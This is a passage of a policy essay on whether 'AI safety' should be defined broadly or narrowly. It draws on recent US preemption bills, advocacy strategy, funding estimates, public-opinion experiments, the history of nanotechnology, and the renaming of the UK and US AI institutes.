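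Two later proposals came closer to that condition. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) compare the two proposals.

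| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Any that specifically regulate AI development, for three years | Those on frontier AI; child-safety laws stay | Those on frontier AI; child-safety and civil rights laws stay |
| Auditors | Need a federal licence | Need a licence | Register and certify themselves |
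| Stopping a dangerous model | Unclear what follows if a company's precautions are inadequate | Government can halt deployment | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |

If Leicht is right, unions and child-safety groups should have fought all three proposals, whereas Bullock's view implies that the carve-outs should have quietened them. The reactions favour Bullock slightly. Americans for Responsible Innovation was milder in a later statement on Trahan and Obernolte's bill. It credited the bill with letting the government halt deployment, but objected that companies would still decide first whether to release a risky model. In October, the critics Hashim and Stanciuc quote were mostly people worried about catastrophe, and they complained that Anthropic's draft gave too little in return for preemption.

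Under that draft, a court could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or very large losses, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking it might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Bullock expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. But Hashim found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including rules on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

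In June, Anthropic had told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). A company spokesperson defended the October draft to Politico as "sensible policies" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Within four days of publication, however, Anthropic conceded that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

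This is not a decisive test of Leicht's argument. Hashim and Stanciuc were writing about the AI safety community and may not have looked for objections from unions. A child-safety group also has little reason to campaign against a leaked draft that no member of Congress has introduced. Its silence would be stronger evidence if the bill were about to pass, but no comparable bill had got that far by the autumn. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

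The June draft faced other obstacles besides the alliance. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", while the industry group NetChoice complained that audits could expose trade secrets. Leicht concedes that the draft was never likely to pass, so its failure can't show that a different alliance would have succeeded.

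Understanding AI notes that SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024. The bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it. SAG-AFTRA did not have to give up any protection for its members in return, as it might in a deal over preemption, but its endorsement suggests that unions will sometimes help pass a narrow safety law when they lose nothing by doing so. This is more useful evidence that an alliance can share a demand than another victory over a moratorium would be.

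### Leicht's case for separate organisations

Leicht proposes having more AI safety organisations, each with its own politics. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), Leicht argued that the existing groups were too alike. They had grown up with the same few funders, held similar views and combined the same kinds of work, so one group's mistake could damage them all. When the campaign for SB 1047 failed, Leicht writes, the backlash hurt most safety organisations, including those that had not put their full effort into supporting it.

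Some organisations could be openly Republican and others firmly on the left. They could also specialise, for example in security, labour policy or AI agents. One group might work with displaced workers while another advised security officials, who might distrust anyone with allies hostile to technology. Leicht would also separate neutral experts from campaigners, so that the experts could explain what scientists agree on without having to defend the campaigners' demands. None of these groups would need a position on every AI issue, and those with a clear speciality could raise money from people who would never fund "AI safety".

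*The Flood* connects this proposal to the problem of passing a law. A federal AI bill will probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and senators from both parties will have to explain their support to very different voters. A conservative group could present safety as a matter of national security while a left-wing group presented it as a check on corporate power. Both could support the same provision without joining each other's fights over jobs or privacy, and each side would hear the demand from people it already trusts.

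Humans First moved in this direction after trying the cross-party approach. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, dozens of people with different politics gathered for the group in a New York church hall in March. A month later it rebranded as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Leicht might welcome the clearer identity, but the change also shows how quickly an organisation can stop being cross-party.

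Leicht considers the question urgent because he expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public and to spend some of that money on politics. He argues that too few organisations are ready to use it, and that concentrated spending attracts opponents. For example, in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, one network of political committees backed Alex Bores, an advocate of AI safety, and a rival network spent heavily against him. Bores lost despite support that Leicht puts at $19 million.

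Separate organisations would also have costs, several of which Leicht acknowledges:

- Safety groups would argue in public and sometimes oppose one another's bills.
- Experienced political operatives would not let funders dictate their tactics.
- A group that tied itself to one party would lose influence when that party lost power, and one that staked its reputation on warnings about cyberattacks would lose credibility if few occurred.
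- New groups would need time to build a reputation, and skilled staff are scarce.

One reader suggested that groups could avoid some of these drawbacks by appearing independent while quietly coordinating. Leicht had already warned in the essay that such pretence rarely works and is even more rarely believable.

Supporters of a single, concentrated effort have a stronger objection. They expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation and doubt that any Democrat can win a majority against labour and child-safety groups. If so, a conservative safety organisation might gain access to politicians who will never pass the law. Leicht replies that extra money achieves little in an already fierce fight, and that persuading politicians in every camp to care should come first.

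A variety of safety groups would also make it easier for a company to find one willing to endorse a weak bill. Bullock expects audits to get weaker if companies can choose their auditors, and endorsements could weaken in the same way. In October, Anthropic faced critics who largely agreed with one another, and it promised changes within days. If a free-market safety group had supported the company, it might have felt less need to promise them.

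## Does a broad definition enlarge or dilute the effort against catastrophe?

The separate organisations that Leicht wants would all need money, skilled staff and lawmakers' time. Supporters of a broad definition expect it to bring in so much more of all three that work on catastrophe would gain even with a modest share. Critics expect the share to be too small. The two sides may agree about how a broad definition works and still disagree about the amounts.

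### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that a narrow field would raise $100 million a year, all of it for catastrophic risk, and a broad field would raise $300 million for harms of every kind. The broad field would provide more money for catastrophic risk only if it spent more than a third of its funds there. A 40% share would come to $120 million, and a 25% share to $75 million.

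More generally, let N be the money the narrow field would raise, B the money the broad field would raise, and s the share of B that goes to catastrophic risk. The broad field puts more money toward catastrophic risk when s × B > N, or s > N/B. If N is $100 million, a broad field that raised $150 million would have to spend more than two-thirds of it on catastrophic risk, while one that raised $1 billion would have to spend more than a tenth.

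In the example, a broad definition brings in $200 million from new donors on top of the original $100 million. If 30% of the original money moves to other harms, work on catastrophe loses $30 million, which 15% of the new money would replace. If none of the original money moves, anything the new donors give to this work is a gain. So if the old donors mostly keep their priorities, a supporter of a broad definition doesn't have to show that new donors care much about extinction.

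The extra money also has to be new. If $200 million was already going to fairness research under the name of AI ethics, relabeling it AI safety raises B without adding any money. Catastrophic risk's share of the field then falls from 100% to a third, but the people working on it have as much money as before.

Some spending helps with both kinds of harm. If a tool for examining a model's internal workings can detect both bias and deception, a critic who counts it only as work on bias will underestimate what the broad field does about catastrophe. The calculation also omits the good that the rest of the $300 million does, which matters to anyone who cares about social harms for their own sake.

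### Staff time and hearings

Some resources can't triple just because more people are interested. Suppose an agency has 12 senior evaluators, all working on bioweapons and loss of control, and a minister adds discrimination and children's wellbeing to its remit without adding staff. N and B are now equal, so the broad remit can't increase the effort against catastrophe, and it maintains that effort only if all 12 evaluators stay on their current subjects. The agency might later use its wider remit to argue for a larger budget, but until it gets one, every evaluator who moves to a new subject leaves one fewer working on bioweapons or loss of control.

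A legislative hearing is similar. If a three-hour hearing would have dealt only with catastrophic risk, adding five other subjects and dividing the time equally leaves 30 minutes for catastrophic risk. But if the committee would never have held a hearing on catastrophic risk alone, as might be the case, those 30 minutes are a gain. Even when the total is fixed, we need to know what would have happened under the narrow definition.

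Rich funders also run short of people. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that expanding existing grantees and starting new organisations compete for "scarce grantmaker time". Money was also limited, since in some budget decisions more for one fund still meant less for another. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, but later that year it still named staff time as the main limit on what it could achieve.

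A wider remit could make this shortage worse, depending on whom it attracts. A specialist in child safety could run grants on chatbots without taking anyone away from alignment research. But the director would have to set priorities for both subjects, and a second director is harder to find than another specialist.

### Who pays for AI safety?

Most private AI safety funding now goes to work on catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone, it committed about as much as in all of 2025.

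Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. It also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress. A $10 million grant will help set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

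Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, compares the field to aviation safety and drug regulation, but asks founders to address the risks of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving also funds work on some of AI's wider effects, but not under the name "AI safety". Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes one such programme, which would spend $10–30 million on health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, especially in poorer countries. That is at most 3% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in the same year.

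The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, gives rough estimates for other private funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Work on risks from transformative AI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Reducing risks from AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people |
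| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Work on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly work on existential risk |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research on AI safety |

With a few smaller funders included, the estimates total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, although they count some money twice because funders give to one another. The digest's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it adds up the public grants of two funds. If we count only technical AI safety research, the figure drops to $157 million, still more than three times the 2024 amount.

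Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field who studies technology culture, also finds that a few donors dominate it. Fortune (2025) reports Weiss-Blatt's tally of more than $1 billion for work on existential risk, much of it from a handful of people linked to effective altruism. Recipients' announcements often name the same funders, so adding recipients' totals to funders' totals would count many dollars twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as backers of the research group.

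According to the digest, surprisingly little money had come from people newly converted to the cause, and all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been involved for years. The foundation's remit is broader than most because it includes young people. But it is weak evidence that breadth attracts new donors, since it is a single case and its money comes from a large stake in OpenAI.

Public money is harder to classify. Britain's Alignment Project has a narrow purpose, and so does the licensing of frontier auditors that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have funded. But much public research counts as AI safety only under a broad definition. A research council's grant for making image classifiers withstand corrupted data would qualify in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, but many people worried about extinction would leave it out. Any total for public research would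 depend heavily on who classified the grants.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pay outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund, which they financed with several foundations to support research on the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects, a phrase that refers to the scope of each project, not the definition of safety. The private totals above exclude companies' spending on their own safety teams.

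### Why the budgets cannot settle the dispute

Private funding for work on catastrophic risk roughly tripled in a year while the largest funder was using "AI safety" in a fairly narrow sense, so the narrow use did not prevent growth. We can't tell whether a broader use would have raised more, or how much of the extra money would have gone to preventing catastrophe.

Coefficient Giving cites other reasons for its urgency. Its staff came to think that transformative AI might arrive sooner, and they wanted organisations to be ready for a wave of new donations. Much of that money depends on the value of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

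In October, shortly before Anthropic listed, Austin Chen, founder of the funding platform Manifund, asked how exposed AI safety's funders would be if the leading companies lost 80% of their value (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). Such a fall could change N far more than any redefinition would.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A broad definition might therefore attract many people who want the effort to go to problems other than catastrophe, raising B while lowering s. But voters do not decide how a private foundation spends its money, and someone who joins because of jobs may come to care about catastrophic risks too.

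### Does news about extinction distract people from present harms?

Many critics of the focus on extinction assume that public attention cannot grow, so talk of future catastrophe draws concern away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants.

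| | Date in 2024 | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February | 3,000 Americans |
| Study 2 | 21 May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| Study 3 | 13 June | 4,800 Americans |

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each study into groups. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

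In Study 1, people rated only whether AI was capable of causing an outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised afterwards that these answers might mix likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 they asked how likely the outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In Study 1, they made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms too, by 0.18 points. The rise in Study 3 was smaller and not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

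One result in Study 2 does suggest distraction. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3 had a larger sample and did not reproduce the drop. Participants in every group of that study also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

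These large experiments are strong evidence against the simple claim that a reader who worries about extinction will stop worrying about bias. They are weaker evidence about which harm would get priority, because participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, but a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage.

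The distraction claim is often more about institutions than newspaper readers. Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) argues that AI companies respond to the threat of regulation by flooding public debate with possible future risks, whereas tobacco companies sowed doubt about present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

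Hoes and Gilardi's distraction hypothesis covers only the effect of existential news on concern about immediate harms. People who fear that a broad definition will dilute work on catastrophe need to know the reverse, whether news about bias, deepfakes or lost jobs reduces concern about extinction. Another researcher could test this with Hoes and Gilardi's published data, because one of their groups read only about immediate risks and also rated existential ones. Until someone does, their result gives only indirect support to the idea that the two kinds of worry can grow together.

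### What happened to "nanotechnology"

Nanotechnology is an earlier example of a term that broadened and then attracted public money. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a lecture on whether matter could be arranged atom by atom. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea and popularised the term in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it to mean molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products with atomic precision. He expected this to bring great benefits, and great dangers if people abused it.

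Researchers working on very small structures with nearer-term practical uses soon began to call their own work nanotechnology. By 1992, according to Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology history*, Drexler was saying "molecular nanotechnology" to distinguish his idea from theirs. Some people worried about extinction did much the same when they adopted the term "AI existential safety".

In 2001 the United States launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which went on to spend billions of dollars. It defined nanotechnology by size, as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres. *An overview of nanotechnology*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, reports that the large majority of this money was not for atomically precise manufacturing. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reported that none of the federal research money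 had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology when it examined the subject, not even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had called for in 2006.

Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, complained that the broad definition of nanotechnology had let specialists in unrelated fields borrow the glamour of Feynman's vision. In his view, the resulting "funding coalition" then obscured that vision, partly because its members misunderstood and distrusted it and partly because they feared public concern about its dangers. In *Dear Mr. President*, a letter of advice on science policy, Drexler accepted that the short-term research was worth doing but objected that it had diverted resources from the core technologies.

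In the break-even calculation, B was in the billions and s was close to zero, so molecular manufacturing gained almost nothing from the broad field's success. But the broad definition may not have reduced its funding either, because Congress might never have paid for molecular manufacturing under any name. In that case, N was also close to zero.

In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Lane and Kalil recall helping to create the initiative in the Clinton White House. They support more spending on nanoscale research as part of a wider effort to reverse cuts in the physical sciences. The desire to rescue physics and engineering budgets may explain the initiative's funding better than the appeal of the word "nanotechnology" does, although the government also drew on Feynman's reputation.

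Many scientists thought molecular manufacturing went unfunded because it would not work. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need "fingers" too fat to fit where the reaction takes place and too sticky to let the atoms go. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines. A later edition of *Engines of Creation* reprints their exchange, which was part of the public quarrel that Stix and Maas regret.

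If Smalley was right, the broad field made a good decision in passing over Drexler's programme, the kind of decision on merit that Harding and Kirk-Giannini would want. But its neglect of the experiments that the National Research Council wanted is harder to defend on those grounds. Experiments could have helped show who was right, and scientific doubt about an idea is a good reason to test it. People worried about catastrophe could take this as a warning that a broad field may leave their ideas untested as well as unfunded, and that its members may later treat the lack of results as evidence against those ideas.

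The comparison has several limits. Molecular manufacturing was a technology that someone had to build, so if it was impossible, neglecting it did no harm. Companies are already spending enormous sums to build AI, and neglecting the catastrophic risk from it will not make that risk go away. Work on catastrophe also has large private funders who can keep supporting it however governments define "AI safety", whereas Drexler depended much more on public money. Finally, conventional nanotechnology researchers borrowed the glamour of a radical vision, whereas people with radical fears about AI borrowed the respectability of conventional safety work, if Krueger's memory of 2015 is right.

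### When an umbrella term wears out

A broad term can also lose its value for everyone under it. Hirsch and Levin (1999), in *Umbrella Advocates Versus Validity Police*, describe how this happened to "organizational effectiveness", once a leading idea in the study of organisations. They call such a term an umbrella construct, meaning a broad concept that covers many different phenomena, and trace its life through four stages:

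1. Researchers are excited by an idea that seems to connect many subjects.
2. Critics object that people are using the word for different things and question whether it is a valid concept.
3. Researchers try to tidy it up by dividing it into types.
4. The concept collapses, and people stop using it to organise research.

*Misgivings about dismantling the opportunity construct* (2017) also applies the model to "opportunity" in entrepreneurship research, where complaints about competing definitions can grow into calls to reconsider the whole concept. "AI safety" seems to be between the second and third stages. Yudkowsky and Nelson dispute what it means, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini's three conceptions and Habli and McDermid's five scopes are attempts to tidy up its meaning. But the model comes mainly from one academic concept, so it is weak evidence that "AI safety" will collapse.

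The collapse of "AI safety" as an umbrella term might not do much damage to the research itself. Hirsch and Levin note that work on the components of organisational effectiveness continued to thrive after interest in the umbrella term declined. Work on alignment, biosecurity and fairness could likewise continue under those names. But governments budget for AI safety, which they do not usually do for a concept in organisational theory. Components with their own funders would probably survive, as most work on catastrophic risk now could, while those that relied on a shared government programme would have to find separate funding.

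## Does breadth win legitimacy or invite political attack?

A programme that depends on government needs politicians who will defend it. Supporters of a broad definition want it to include harms that people can already see and that worry both parties, which would make AI safety an ordinary public concern rather than a small group's preoccupation. Critics think some of those harms are so contentious that disputes over them will spread to everything else called safety. Britain and the United States provide a partial test, since both announced AI Safety Institutes around the time of the 2023 summit and both removed "safety" from the name in 2025.

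### The case for visible harms

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how AI affects society, made the argument two months before the summit. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, urged the government to build agreement around an "expansive definition of safety". They included four kinds of harm:

- accidents, such as car crashes or discrimination in sorting job applications
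- misuse, such as deliberate misinformation
- harms from making AI, such as poor working conditions and environmental damage
- structural harms, such as the concentration of economic power in a few companies

Their case rests partly on evidence, since researchers had documented bias in existing systems, whereas forecasts of extinction or mass unemployment were difficult or impossible to prove. An international agreement limited to extreme risks would, they argued, leave out every system then in use. They also appealed to public trust. People trust medicines, flights and food because safety rules protect things they value, and Davies and Birtwistle count affordable food among those things. Food inspectors rarely deal with prices, so the comparison also shows how far a definition of safety based on what people value can stretch.

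Vice President Kamala Harris took up the same theme in London on 1 November 2023. A background note for reporters, published by the American Presidency Project (2023), lists "Defining AI Safety" among the speech's key goals. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons, which she called profound threats that demanded global action. She then suggested that the threat is also existential for an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, or for the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She said safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". She also announced the US AI Safety Institute and an initial $200 million from ten philanthropies for work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

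Alondra Nelson told Albergotti that young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers all had "some bipartisan support". The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to protect state AI laws suggests that she was right about at least some visible harms. But her examples did not include racial bias, the subject that critics expected to cause trouble.

Nelson and the Ada Lovelace Institute also signed the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Civil Society Communique* (2023). The signatories complained that the summit had invited too few civil society groups, and warned that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI could concentrate its power further. This argument is about who takes part, so an institute that worked only on catastrophe could still consult trade unions and people from poorer countries, and might gain some legitimacy by doing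 so.

### The "woke AI" prediction

In March 2024 someone who had attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee described the opposite danger to Albergotti. This person said that content moderation is inherently political, unlike preventing bioweapons, and that if "AI safety" covered both, it might come to mean what conservatives called "woke AI". Google's Gemini model had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complained that confusing the terms helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

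Politicians who dislike work on bias will attack it whatever it is called. People worried about catastrophe have more reason to fear that the attack will spread to work on bioweapon risks and loss of control because that work is also called "AI safety."

Vice President JD Vance seemed to confirm the prediction at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He ridiculed image generators that showed George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias. But he made his remark about "hand-wringing about safety" while discussing power plants and chip factories, not diversity.

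Vance also said that protecting a child from an online predator was quite different from keeping an adult away from an opinion the government considered misinformation. On this evidence, Nelson and the anonymous attendee were both partly right, because child safety had support in both parties while content moderation drew political attacks.

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order that stopped federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias, according to Michigan Public (2025). The order defined such bias to include diversity, equity and inclusion, which it called "an existential threat to reliable AI". Within two years, both sides had used the language of extinction to argue about bias. The White House also planned to remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from federal AI safety guidelines.

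### What the institutes dropped and kept

Three days after Vance spoke, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the UK institute's new name was the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained which subjects it would cover in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, set out the changes to the US institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

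| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept, as risks from "the models themselves" | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Left to other government programmes | Not mentioned |
| Other priorities | Fraud and child sexual abuse | Rivals' AI systems, hidden backdoors and burdensome foreign regulation |

Kyle pointed out that the British government funds ways of reducing discrimination through a separate programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This is close to the division of labour that Albergotti had recommended, and a government can adopt it while still thinking that bias matters. The Ada Lovelace Institute was still unhappy. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, alongside Kyle's assurance that the AI Security Institute's work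 "won't change".

In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) claimed that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, made much the same claim, according to Fortune (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the testing priorities of 2023, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. But if Kyle and Hogarth were describing the staff's actual work, the renaming changed little and can't show that breadth had harmed the institute. The institute also went on to run the Alignment Project, so research on loss of control continued after the renaming.

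Loss of control fared less well in the American announcement. Lutnick wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and loss of control of a very advanced system is hard to demonstrate before it happens. But in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the new centre as a continuation of the institute's "core mission".

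The instructions to outside researchers changed more visibly. The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also runs a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the agency asked prospective members for expertise in one or more of 17 areas. By October 2026, NIST listed only 11. It had removed seven:

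- AI safety
- trustworthy AI
- responsible AI
- AI fairness
- red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses
- cooperation between people and AI
- sociotechnical methods

It had added security vulnerabilities. "AI safety" disappeared along with "AI fairness", which is the best official evidence that hostility to one term spread to the other.

The consortium changed its vocabulary more than its projects. When NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name in May 2026, it restarted a group on chemical and biological security. It also planned a group on "bias effects" and misinformation to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists privacy engineering and the authentication of digital content among the consortium's new focus areas. Some social harms could therefore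 remain on the agenda if officials presented them as security or reliability problems.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the scientists' daily work has changed. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the campaign against ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's researchers and their partners. NIST says in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that much of the earlier work will continue. But it also restricts members to a fixed public statement about the consortium and asks to review their opinion articles before publication, so a lack of complaints from members would be weak evidence that the work is unchanged.

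### Other reasons for the renamings

Harris announced the American institute in the same speech in which she defined safety broadly, and she ran for president against Trump the following year. His administration would have had reason to dislike the institute even if it had worked only on bioweapons. Fortune (2025) suggested that cuts to the institute might fit Trump's dislike of his predecessor's policies, although Lutnick had recently praised NIST's AI scientists. NIST (2026) cited Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI in its notice announcing the consortium's new direction.

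Both governments also wanted to please industry. Kyle said his changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", while the Commerce Department made its centre the industry's main point of contact for testing. A company that dislikes regulation may object to compulsory bioweapons tests as much as to bias audits, so its opposition need not depend on how broadly safety is defined. Industry pressure can also favour regulation, however. Vance accused established companies of wanting safety rules for their own benefit and presented himself as a defender of startups.

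Competition with China explains the work the American centre gained better than the work it lost. Vance warned about authoritarian governments that steal AI and export cheap surveillance equipment, and Lutnick told the centre to look for hidden vulnerabilities in rivals' systems. Those concerns justify testing foreign models, but they don't explain why NIST would stop asking for experts on fairness.

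Some people disliked "safety" because they associated it with extinction. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng welcomed Vance's emphasis on opportunity and proposed replacing the term "AI safety". He compared it to "laptop safety", arguing that people can use a laptop or an AI system well or badly, but neither is safe or unsafe in itself. An aeroplane is different, because a badly built one may crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot.

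The aeroplane example weakens Ng's argument. People who fear loss of control think that a capable system could pursue aims its makers never intended, even when its users are careful. If so, the fault would lie in how developers built it, as with the aeroplane. Ng dismisses such worries as "science-fiction AI fears" and thinks the 2023 summit wasted time on them. But Ng also wants to stamp out sexual deepfakes, misinformation and addictive applications, which a broad definition covers. Restricting "AI safety" to catastrophe would have removed these harms from the agenda while keeping the fears that Ng ridicules.

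A later renaming makes it even harder to draw conclusions from the earlier ones, because it suggests that the administration changes names readily and may not need much provocation from a broad definition. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports the White House's explanation that the new term better captures the technology's promise, and compares the order with Trump's renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's view that Trump was rebranding AI "amid calls to rein in its development".

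The American centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. This was more than a year after Lutnick set out a security agenda that did not mention bias, so the narrower agenda had not made the centre's position secure.

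The renamings show that a government can drop bias from its agenda, and even the word "safety", while continuing to test AI for weapons and cyberattack risks. That should reassure people who feared that a dispute over diversity would end all work on catastrophe, although the American treatment of loss of control is less reassuring. We can't tell from the renamings whether breadth caused the attack, because neither country had a comparable institute devoted only to catastrophe. But the renamings are evidence against the hope that breadth would protect the institutes, since whatever support the wider agenda had attracted did not preserve their names or keep bias within the British institute's remit.

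### Does talk of extinction alienate the public?

The legitimacy argument also depends on what voters think. If warnings about extinction put them off, a narrow definition would be a political disadvantage even if no government were hostile. Recent polls on AI asked very different questions.

| Poll | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likely American voters, published with the Pro-Human declaration in 2026 | Whether to prohibit superintelligence until proven safe | 69% in favour |
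| Gallup, United States, October 2025 | Whether to have rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI's capabilities develop more slowly | 80% in favour |
| Gallup, United States, May 2026 | Whether to have data centres near the respondent's community | About 70% against |
| Seismic, more than 10,000 people in five countries | Whether loss of control of AI is a concern | 36%, down from 67% two years earlier |

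The first result makes it unlikely that the public rejects the whole subject. But "until proven safe" makes a prohibition sound like ordinary caution, and respondents didn't have to give up anything else they wanted. Gallup's 2025 question did mention a tradeoff, slower progress, and 80% still said yes. But it combined AI safety with data security. Someone worried only about stolen passwords could have said yes, as could someone worried about extinction, so a politician can't tell from the 80% which kind of safety people want.

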